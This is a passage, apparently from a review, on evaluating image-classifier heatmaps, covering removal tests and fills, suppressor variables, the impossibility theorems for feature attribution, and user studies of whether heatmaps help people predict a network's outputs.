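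Gomez and Mouchère suspected that unfamiliar images were part of the problem. Their CUB network classified 76.6% of normal test photographs correctly, but only 44.1% of photographs altered in the same ways as in the removal tests. They then trained networks on both normal and altered images, using a loss function meant to make confidence match accuracy. Accuracy fell slightly on normal photographs, to 73.9%, but rose to 58.1% on altered ones, so lost information cannot explain all of the original network's errors.

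On CUB, this training also made the results more consistent. Among four methods that alter the image, RISE had the best deletion score on about 60% of the photographs with the original network and on more than 80% with the new one. Across all datasets and scores, the best combination of training changes raised $\alpha$ by an average of 0.08, but some scores became less consistent. A ranking obtained on the new network applies to the original, which is the one the user wanted to explain, only if both rely on similar features.

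High agreement doesn't make a score correct either. A score that ranked methods alphabetically would have an $\alpha$ of 1. A more realistic example is the version of the grid pointing game in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024), in which two of the four photographs show the target class. For a ResNet-50, $\alpha$ was 0.71 on ImageNet and 0.88 on an easy set of cats and sports cars, but a heatmap that marks a single pixel in a photograph of the target class would get a perfect score.

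Deletion would not reward that heatmap in the same way, because the test needs a ranking of all the pixels. But a centred blob could score well on deletion, so Stassin's check with dummy methods is useful for removal tests too. An evaluator should run the random ranking, the blob and an edge filter with every fill. If a fill cannot distinguish established methods from these dummies, its ranking of the methods has little value.

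### Reliance relative to a fill

In the example with two regions, both sets of measurements are correct. The network relies more on region 1 when the fill is black and more on region 2 when the fill is a blur. A removal test measures how much the output changes when the fill replaces a region's original content, so using a different fill changes what the test measures.

Some features have an obvious replacement, like the bare branches that replaced the willow leaves in the warbler example. To test whether a hospital tag affects a diagnosis, an evaluator can replace the tag with the plain background found in X-rays without one. But outside rendered datasets such as FunnyBirds, a bird's beak has no natural replacement.

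Where there is no obvious replacement, the evaluator can use several fills and report each result separately. If region 1 has a larger effect than region 2 with black, blur and interpolation, the claim that the network relies more on region 1 doesn't depend on any one fill. If the order changes between fills, averaging the results would hide the reason, which may be informative. For example, if the output changes when a region is recoloured but not when it is blurred, the network probably relies on the region's colour more than on its fine detail.

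## What theory says heatmaps can reveal

A removal test can show that a network relies on a feature without showing what the network uses it for. Sometimes the feature contains no information about the label, and researchers disagree about whether a heatmap should mark such features.

### A rock that helps to classify a bird

Suppose a network distinguishes a pale species of bird ($y = 1$) from a dark one ($y = -1$), and half the photographs show each. The bird's brightness in a photograph, $x_1$, depends on its plumage and on the daylight $d$. The brightness of a grey rock beside it, $x_2$, depends only on the daylight:

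$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The daylight is independent of the species and averages 0 on this scale. The network computes $f = x_1 - x_2$, which equals $y$, so it is always right.

For a dark bird on a bright day, with $y = -1$ and $d = 3$, the bird's brightness is 2, the rock's is 3 and the output is −1. If an evaluator sets the rock's brightness to its mean of 0, the output becomes 2, which has the wrong sign. The network therefore relies on the rock, even though the rock alone gives no information about the species. The rock is a suppressor because the network uses it to cancel the effect of daylight on the bird's brightness.

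For this photograph, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, the basic rule of LRP, occlusion with a fill of zero and the usual version of SHAP all give the bird a score of 2 and the rock a score of −3. The rock's score is larger in magnitude, even though the rock contains no information about the species.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from the same two equations, as does *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025). They then let the two features contain different noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$. The weights of the best possible classifier have the ratio

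$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\, s_1}{s_2}$$

If $c$ is 0.8 and the noise in the first feature is three times as strong as in the second, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times the size of the informative feature's. Keeping only the highest-scoring features therefore doesn't remove suppressors from an explanation.

### The case for marking only informative features

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard the rock's score as a mistake. They propose that an explanation method should have the statistical association property, which they define for a feature $x_j$ with importance score $e_j$:

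$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of", so a method may mark only features that are statistically associated with the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already defined importance by this kind of dependence.

Most of the popular methods lack this property. Haufe and colleagues report that the gradient, LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME, Shapley values and SHAP all give suppressors non-zero importance. They say the same of pixel flipping, a removal test, because removing a suppressor makes the network less accurate. A removal test can therefore give a heatmap a better score for marking the rock.

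In the analysis by Wilming and colleagues, the methods that gave the suppressor zero all use the statistics of the data as well as the network. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the network's output. In the bird example, the rock's covariance with the output is $\mathrm{Cov}(d, y) = 0$ and the bird's is $\mathrm{Var}(y) = 1$, so Pattern assigns heat only to the bird.

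People already read heatmaps as if the property held, which is the main argument for it. A radiologist who sees heat on tissue unrelated to cancer may reject a good classifier, although the classifier may be using that tissue to correct for differences between scans. Or suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model will still use age to interpret the reading, and a doctor who sees age highlighted in the explanation could wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor.

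Haufe and colleagues question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. If the daylight rises from 3 to 5, the bird and the rock both become brighter and the output stays at −1. But if someone uses editing software to brighten only the rock from 3 to 5, the output falls to −3. Anyone making a claim about reliance therefore has to specify which change they mean.

### The case for marking everything the network relies on

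Sensitivity, one of Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms for Integrated Gradients, requires a feature to get a non-zero score if an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and their outputs differ. The photograph with a bird at 2 and a rock at 3 differs only in the rock from a baseline with the bird at 2 and the rock at 0. The network outputs −1 for the photograph and 2 for the baseline, so sensitivity requires a non-zero score for the rock. The statistical association property requires a score of zero, so no method can satisfy both on this network.

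Sensitivity is a good choice for auditing a network. Suppose a cloud shades the rock but not the bird. The network then mistakes the dark bird for a pale one, just as it did when the evaluator set the rock's brightness to 0. Pattern's heatmap alone would not have warned an auditor of this failure. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses, for example to remove unused ones.

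The association property also does not require the network to use a marked feature. In the warbler example, the network relied on willow leaves and ignored the beak. A heatmap that marks the beak still satisfies the property, because beaks differ between species. Pattern would probably mark the beak too, because it is correlated with the leaves and therefore with the network's output. A correct heatmap must satisfy the property, but satisfying it reveals little about which features the network uses.

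The two sides therefore need different ground truths. A biologist who wants to know what distinguishes two species should score heatmaps against informative features and count any highlighting of the rock as an error. An auditor who wants to know what could change the network's output should score them against the features the network relies on. Those include the rock, so a heatmap that leaves it out is wrong.

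Shapley values involve a similar choice because they need a rule for handling missing features. The interventional version fills them in independently of the features that remain. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), people call this version "true to the model" because it credits only features that the model uses. The observational version, called "true to the data", fills them in with values that are likely given the remaining features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice should depend on the application.

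The observational version can credit a feature that the network ignores. If a network uses only the beak, but beak and wing colour always occur together, knowing the wing colour is enough to predict the output, so the wings get half the credit. Yet this version doesn't satisfy the association property either. If the daylight in the bird example is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the observational scores for the photograph are about −0.27 for the bird and −0.73 for the rock.

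An auditor can combine the two approaches by first finding which features the network relies on and then checking in the data whether each is associated with the label. This would distinguish the willow leaves from the rock, which matters when deciding what to fix. Clark and colleagues point out in their watermark paper that an unstable association can make a network fail on new data, whereas using a suppressor often improves its performance. Training the network to ignore the rock would make it worse at recognising birds.

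### When features are informative only together

The association property has its own problem when applied to features one at a time. In the XAI-TRIS task where the label depends on whether two letters match in shade, a heatmap that satisfied the property could not mark either letter, although together they determine the label.

Martin and Haufe (2026) concede in *cc-Shapley* that looking at features separately is not enough. Their example, the product of two variables that are each 0 or 1, doesn't quite show this, because either variable alone still helps predict the product. Their point holds if the values are −1 and 1, which is equivalent to the matching letters example.

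Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that considers features together without assigning importance to suppressors. In one of their examples, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise glucose, so a high reading is weaker evidence of diabetes after a large breakfast. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates a negative score, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes. Martin and Haufe instead calculate what would happen if someone set the glucose value directly. This breaks the connection between glucose and breakfast, so carbohydrates get no importance.

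This solution requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and nobody has one for the pixels of a photograph. Its formula also uses the expected label rather than the network's output, so it can help identify informative features but can't show what a particular network relies on.

### What the impossibility theorems state

Even if everyone agreed that heatmaps should explain the network, some could not answer a basic question about it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024) for methods with two properties. The first is completeness, as defined for Integrated Gradients, with the output averaged over the baselines if there are several. The second is linearity. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score must be the score its own function would get alone. Integrated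 Gradients and the usual version of SHAP have both properties.

The question is how the output behaves when a feature changes by at most $\delta$ from its current value. A user wants to decide between two possible behaviours, for example that the output stays flat or that it rises. The user may apply any rule, including a random one, but sees only the heatmap. Sensitivity here means the rule's lowest probability of being right over all models in the class with one behaviour, and specificity is the same for the other behaviour. The theorem is

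$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss already achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the range of changes in question, as a black baseline does for a bright pixel. Second, the model class must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the current value with linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this second requirement.

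The proof changes the model outside the range of inputs the user is examining. In this example, a pixel has a brightness of 0.6, the baseline is black (0), and the user is examining brightness changes of up to 0.1. The table shows the outputs of three models, which change linearly between the listed values.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0.6 | Output at 0.7 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
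| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a single pixel, completeness requires the score to equal the model's output at 0.6 minus its output at 0. Model A ignores the pixel and model B reacts strongly to it, but both get a score of 0. If we use this score to judge the model sensitive to the pixel with probability $h$, we are right about B with probability $h$ and right about A with probability $1 - h$, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. Model C gets a high score although small changes to the pixel have no effect. Linearity extends the argument to whole images, because adding separate functions for the other pixels doesn't change this pixel's score.

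Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem describes what users therefore cannot infer from its scores. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they summarise the result as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

### How much the theorems rule out

The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, so a method can still do better than guessing on the networks people train. SHAP did so in Zhou and colleagues' tests with planted features.

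Bilodeau and colleagues recognise that training might produce more manageable networks, so they also ran experiments. They trained CNNs on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs, then varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range. They asked whether raising a pixel's value would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the pixel. On images, all the methods they tested were close to random guessing, including the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which lack the two properties. These three sometimes did much better than guessing on tables of data.

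The image experiments are weak evidence about heatmaps as people use them, because users look at regions, such as a beak or a watermark, and a single pixel rarely has much effect. The theorem also covers groups of features, but the experiments did not test groups.

A defender of Integrated Gradients could also reply that the method was meant to divide up the difference in the model's output between the photograph and the baseline, not to predict the effect of small changes, and that model C's score of 0.5 correctly reflects that difference. This defence of the method is fair, but it doesn't justify how people interpret the scores. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect.

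The defence also fails when features interact. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs of 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives $x_2$ a score of 0, yet setting $x_2$ to its baseline value reduces the output from 1 to 0.

The theorems are compatible with several uses of heatmaps. All the common methods recover the behaviour of a linear model. The gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature, although how small they must be depends on the model.

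Restricting the set of possible models can also make explanations informative. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set. They measure complexity by how well a set of models can fit random labels. By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at one point doesn't limit the function's values at other points. It becomes informative if the model's slopes and curvature are limited.

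For example, suppose the slope is 2 and the curvature is at most 4. A step of 0.1 then changes the output by 0.2, give or take 0.02. If the curvature could be as high as 400, the uncertainty would be 2, and the slope would be almost useless for predicting the effect of the step. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers either disclose such limits or show that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Their analysis covers tabular data, so its value for image networks is uncertain. Limiting only the slope would not fix Integrated Gradients or SHAP, because the counterexamples from Bilodeau and colleagues still apply under that limit.

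The most direct option is to change the input and run the network. If one random change exposes the network's sensitivity with probability $q$, then $n$ changes all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. When $q = 0.4$, at least one of five changes exposes it 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises quickly when several pixels can vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten pixels and a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% effect more than 90% of the time.

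That number is high because the user wants to rule out every possible combination of changes. Checking one specified change, such as replacing willow leaves with bare branches, takes only one run per photograph. The result applies only to that change, just as the result of a removal test applies only to the chosen fill.

### When no single heatmap is correct

Direct queries give definite outputs, but those outputs may not determine a unique heatmap. Suppose two detectors output 1 or 0 for the earlier species, which has a hooked beak and blue wings. One detector outputs 1 if either cue is present, and the other only if both cues are, so the two detectors agree on a complete bird. The table shows three reasonable ways to score the cues.

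| Score for each cue | Either cue is enough | Both cues are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when the cue is removed from the complete bird | beak 0, wings 0 | beak 1, wings 1 |
| Rise in output when the cue is added to a bird with neither | beak 1, wings 1 | beak 0, wings 0 |
| Shapley value, the average over both orders | beak ½, wings ½ | beak ½, wings ½ |

Each row is accurate for the effect it measures, but the first row makes the either-or detector appear to ignore both cues, and the second does the same to the other detector. Shapley values avoid both problems but give the two detectors identical heatmaps.

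Asking for the smallest sufficient region doesn't produce a unique answer either. For the either-or detector, the beak alone and the wings alone are both correct answers. Günther and colleagues note the same ambiguity in anchors (sets of feature values that suffice to fix a prediction) and counterfactual explanations (descriptions of a change that would alter the prediction).

A heatmap can also switch completely when two cues are nearly tied. Suppose the detector outputs the larger of two cue strengths, with the beak at 1 and the wings at 0.9. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives the beak the whole score of 1 and the wings 0, even though removing the beak would lower the output only to 0.9. If the wings rise to 1.1, they get the whole score and the beak gets 0.

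Two detectors can give the same output for every image but process the cues differently. One might check for the beak first and examine the wings only if it finds no beak, while the other checks the wings first. When an image shows both, it seems natural to say that the first detector used the beak and the second used the wings. But Sundararajan and colleagues require a method to give identical heatmaps for networks with identical outputs, so a method that meets this requirement cannot mark the beak for one and the wings for the other. An evaluator who wants to know which cue the network processed has to give up that requirement.

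Redundancy also leads separately trained networks to rely on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, claims that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The bird example shows how faithfulness conflicts with stability. If one network relies on the beak and an equally accurate one relies on the wings, faithful heatmaps for the two must differ. Unlike the either-or detector, though, each network can still have a clearly correct heatmap.

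Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This is true of the either-or detector until the evaluator specifies a change. If the change is removing only the beak, the detector's output does not change, so a heatmap that claims to show the effect of that removal is wrong if it assigns the beak any value other than 0.

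An evaluator can avoid the ambiguity by reporting the outputs for every combination of cues, but even ten image regions would require 1,024 runs. Combining several heatmaps into a graph takes less computation. The graph shows different minimal changes to the prediction, so the beak and the wings can appear as alternatives. Bilodeau and colleagues attribute this approach to Shitole and colleagues.

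## Experiments with people who use the heatmaps

Engineers and doctors draw their own conclusions from heatmaps, so researchers also test what people learn from them. For example, a faithful heatmap would highlight the willow leaves that the classifier used to recognise a warbler. A participant who sees this heatmap might find it convincing, name the leaves as the feature the classifier uses, or predict that the classifier will fail on a warbler sitting on a bare branch.

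Participants can show that they have learned what the network relies on only by naming the feature or predicting the network's output on a new photograph, because only these answers can be wrong about the network. To check a named feature, experimenters must already know what the network relies on. They can check a prediction by running the network on the new photograph, but they need to choose that photograph carefully. If the network recognizes warblers by the willow leaves around them, and every test photograph of a warbler includes those leaves, a participant who wrongly believes that the network uses the beak will still predict its output correctly.

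### Finding a heatmap convincing

Many user studies only collect impressions. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated heatmaps on two questions that have no right or wrong answer: whether the heatmaps gave enough information to understand a network's decision, and whether the students trusted the classification as a result.

*HIVE* compared such impressions with the network's actual errors. The researchers ran 19 online studies with 50 people each, testing Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. In one task, participants saw a photo of a bird from CUB with an explanation of the network's prediction, and judged whether it was right. The researchers hid the species names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

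| Share of predictions that participants believed | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network was right | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Network was wrong | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |

With Grad-CAM, participants believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones, and their average confidence ratings were nearly the same (2.8 and 2.9). The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias. However, no group judged the predictions without an explanation, so some of the trust may not come from the heatmaps. A faithful heatmap may also fail to reveal an error. If a network mistakes a warbler for a sparrow because of its streaked breast, a heatmap that highlights the breast is correct and looks reasonable.

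*Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues, 2021) compared nine methods in three experiments, with about 20 to 25 responses per survey. The first two experiments used photographs of 20 kinds of animal, and only the third used CUB.

- **Predictability:** participants saw heatmaps for four classes and picked the one for the true class. Grad-CAM did best, at 43.9%, and FullGrad, which combines gradients from several layers, scored 23.7%. Guessing would give 25%.
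- **Reliability:** participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the heatmaps justified a misclassification. All nine methods averaged between 3.11 and 3.38.
- **Consistency:** participants saw five photographs of the same bird species and rated whether the heatmaps focused on the same parts. FullGrad did best, with 4.51 out of 5, and Grad-CAM came last, with 3.22.

The consistency ratings are weak evidence of what the network used. A method that outlined every bird would look perfectly consistent, and FullGrad's poor result in the first experiment suggests that its heatmaps may not depend much on the class. Faithful heatmaps might even have to be inconsistent, for example if the network uses the beak when it is visible and the wings when it is not.

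Other studies ask participants questions that have a right answer, but the questions are about the photograph instead of the network. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) showed 43 people a heatmap and a masked image and asked them to name the object. If a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, a faithful heatmap would produce a masked image of snow, so nobody would name the dog and the method would get a low score.

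### Naming the feature

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to name features and predict outputs. The network was a VGG16 that detected 20 kinds of object. For each of 14 photographs, participants saw 12 similar training images along with the network's results: six where it had correctly found the cat or horse, three where it had missed the animal, and three where it had reported one that wasn't there. Half the participants also saw LRP heatmaps for these examples, and half saw the network's class scores, so the four groups saw heatmaps, scores, both or neither. Nobody saw a heatmap for the photograph itself.

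Participants listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to. Features that a heatmap could highlight, such as ears or legs, made up 83.9% of those named by people who saw heatmaps and 54.6% of those named by the others. For horses, people who saw heatmaps mentioned legs, outline, tail and belly more often than the others did, and background and colour less often.

The heatmaps changed what people noticed, and Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that they helped participants learn about some features the network is sensitive to. But the measure counts features that a heatmap could show, whether or not the network used them. Removing the horses' legs from the images and rerunning the network would have tested whether it relied on them. The researchers also warn that heatmaps may distract people from properties such as contrast and lighting, which affect the output but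 have no particular location.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper that introduced TCAV, compared people's judgments with an approximate reference. Fifty people looked at heatmaps and judged which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. But whenever one of the two heatmap methods communicated the right concept, the other communicated the wrong one. We would expect an average near 50% if people read both kinds of heatmap as intended and one kind was misleading each time. The result therefore shows that the heatmaps were unreliable, but it doesn't show that people couldn't read them.

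A simple alternative to an explanation is to show people many images with the network's outputs. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 240 people and generated images, for which each attribute's relevance to the network could be measured. Participants who saw only images and outputs identified the relevant attributes better than those given concept-based explanations, and about as well as those shown counterfactual images. The study did not include heatmaps, but a heatmap study needs the same comparison because people can learn a lot from the outputs alone.

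### Predicting the output

Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants to predict whether the network would detect the animal in each of 14 photographs. Participants who had seen heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who had not (p = 0.045). Showing class scores made no reliable difference to accuracy.

Even 60.7% is low, because someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, six times correctly and four times wrongly. Participants tended to assume that the network would be right, predicting this in 67.3% of cases, although it was right in only 42.9%.

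Across all groups, participants' accuracy was 79.4% when the network was right, 46.9% when it reported an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% when it missed one that was. The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% for the two kinds of error. These figures probably cover only the people who saw heatmaps, because they fit that group's overall accuracy. If so, the heatmaps helped most with missed animals, raising accuracy from about 30% to 44%. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design does not support firm conclusions about separate kinds of error.

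In *HIVE*, participants saw Grad-CAM heatmaps for four unnamed bird species and picked the species they thought was correct and the one they thought the network had chosen. When the network was right, they identified the correct species 71.2% of the time and the network's choice 69.2% of the time. When the network was wrong, they identified the correct species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing, but still identified the network's choice 53.6% of the time.

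The heatmaps therefore contained some information about the network's output. But participants could see the heatmaps while answering, so they may have picked the strongest one without learning which feature mattered. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a method could get a perfect score on such a test simply by encoding the network's prediction in its heatmaps.

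Colin and colleagues avoided this by showing heatmaps only during training. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted the network's output for seven new images without heatmaps. One group trained without heatmaps, and a control group saw heatmaps computed from the image alone. The full study had 1,150 participants, and the analysis included about 30 per group.

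The experiments used three tasks. One network distinguished huskies from wolves by the image backgrounds, another distinguished two families of leaves, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the first and third tasks, the network had misclassified half the images, so knowing the animals didn't help. The table shows each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without heatmaps. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

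| Heatmaps seen in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the final husky session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1% of the outputs correctly, compared with 62.9% for people who had trained without heatmaps. This is good evidence that heatmaps can teach people about a shortcut. The control heatmaps didn't have this effect, so the improvement did not come just from having something extra to look at. But the best method depended on the task, and no method helped with the foxes.

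### Do methods with better scores help people more?

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had 320 lay users judge whether a ResNet-34's label for a photograph was right. Everyone saw the network's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the predicted class. Others saw a heatmap from a separate object detector that did not use the network, or the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

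| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object detector's heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

These averages include images that the researchers had altered to fool the network. Grad-CAM helped no more than a heatmap that contained no information about the network's decision.

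Nguyen and colleagues then correlated people's accuracy with three localization scores, including IoU and the pointing game, for 150 correctly classified photographs from each dataset. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases. *HIVE* also found almost no correlation between people's confidence and the IoU, pointing game or energy-based pointing game scores of Grad-CAM heatmaps.

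The weak correlations in the 2021 study may be partly due to noise. Given its numbers of participants and questions, only about two people would have judged each ImageNet image with each explanation. With two answers, accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so it is a very rough measure of how much a heatmap helped. In addition, localization scores measure whether a heatmap falls on the object, not whether it shows what the model relies on, so these results don't show whether greater faithfulness helps people.

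Colin and colleagues tested this using deletion scores. The methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful in the husky and leaf tasks, and the overall relation was weak, possibly negative. But Vandersmissen and Oramas found that deletion favours scattered heatmaps, which are probably harder for people to read, so any negative relation may reflect the heatmaps' appearance. In the husky task, simpler heatmaps, as measured by how well the image files compress, were indeed more useful.

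Newer comparisons have not settled whether methods with better automatic scores are more useful to people. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, tested LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation with 166 people. Which method came out best depended on whether the methods were compared by participants' ratings, their performance on tasks or automatic scores. *ConEx* (2026), by contrast, reports that its own method had the best insertion and deletion scores on CUB and also did best in a human evaluation of understandability. That result covers only one method, so it does not establish that better scores generally mean more useful heatmaps.

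Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, point out that heatmaps from different methods also differ in appearance and complexity, so comparing methods cannot isolate the effect of correctness. They instead showed 200 people line graphs of artificial data, each with a highlighted stretch that supposedly explained a simulated classifier's decision, and set how correct the highlighting was. It overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, and could see the highlighting throughout.

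Participants' accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, but it was no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Correctness therefore matters to people, but a small improvement in a faithfulness score may not help them. These exact levels probably don't carry over to photographs, where people have prior knowledge and a heatmap can be wrong in many other ways.

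Some participants in the experiment also predicted the classifier's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, so ratings are least informative when the explanation is flawed.

### When people learn nothing from a heatmap

A null result does not show that a heatmap is unfaithful. *HIVE* tested heatmaps from BagNet, which are faithful by design because BagNet predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total. Participants only had to pick the heatmap with the most red to identify BagNet's prediction. They did so 50.4% of the time on birds that BagNet classified correctly and 30.0% of the time, hardly better than guessing, on the others. *HIVE* suggests that the heatmaps for the top classes look too similar for people to tell apart. Baer and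 colleagues also found that only some participants predicted well above chance, even when the highlighting was completely correct.

Heatmaps may also omit the information that a task requires. If a network distinguishes two kinds of fox by the shape of their ears, a faithful heatmap highlights the ears of both, and the participant still doesn't know which shape belongs to which class. Colin and colleagues think this is why heatmaps didn't help participants with the foxes. Across their tasks, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

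Sometimes the heatmap doesn't show what participants need to know for their task. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that researchers have not agreed on what heatmaps are for. A heatmap of all the evidence for "warbler" may highlight the whole bird, which doesn't help someone work out why the network predicted "warbler" rather than "sparrow".

The effect of a heatmap also depends on what is shown with it. According to the review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), heatmaps alone did not improve diagnostic accuracy in one medical study, but heatmaps shown with the AI's predictions and scores did. The review also finds that other kinds of explanation usually helped people more than heatmaps. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) found that similar training images affected people's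 sense of whether an ambiguous classification was correct only when the relevant parts were highlighted. This result concerns people's impressions, but it shows that the way researchers display examples can change their effect.

To find out why heatmaps failed to help participants predict a network's outputs, experimenters could add a group that sees ideal heatmaps. They could train a network that has to use a planted watermark, confirm that it does, and show this group heatmaps that mark exactly the watermark. If this group also fails to predict the outputs, the problem is the display or the task. If it succeeds while participants with Grad-CAM heatmaps fail, the problem is the Grad-CAM heatmaps, which may be too coarse or highlight the wrong place.
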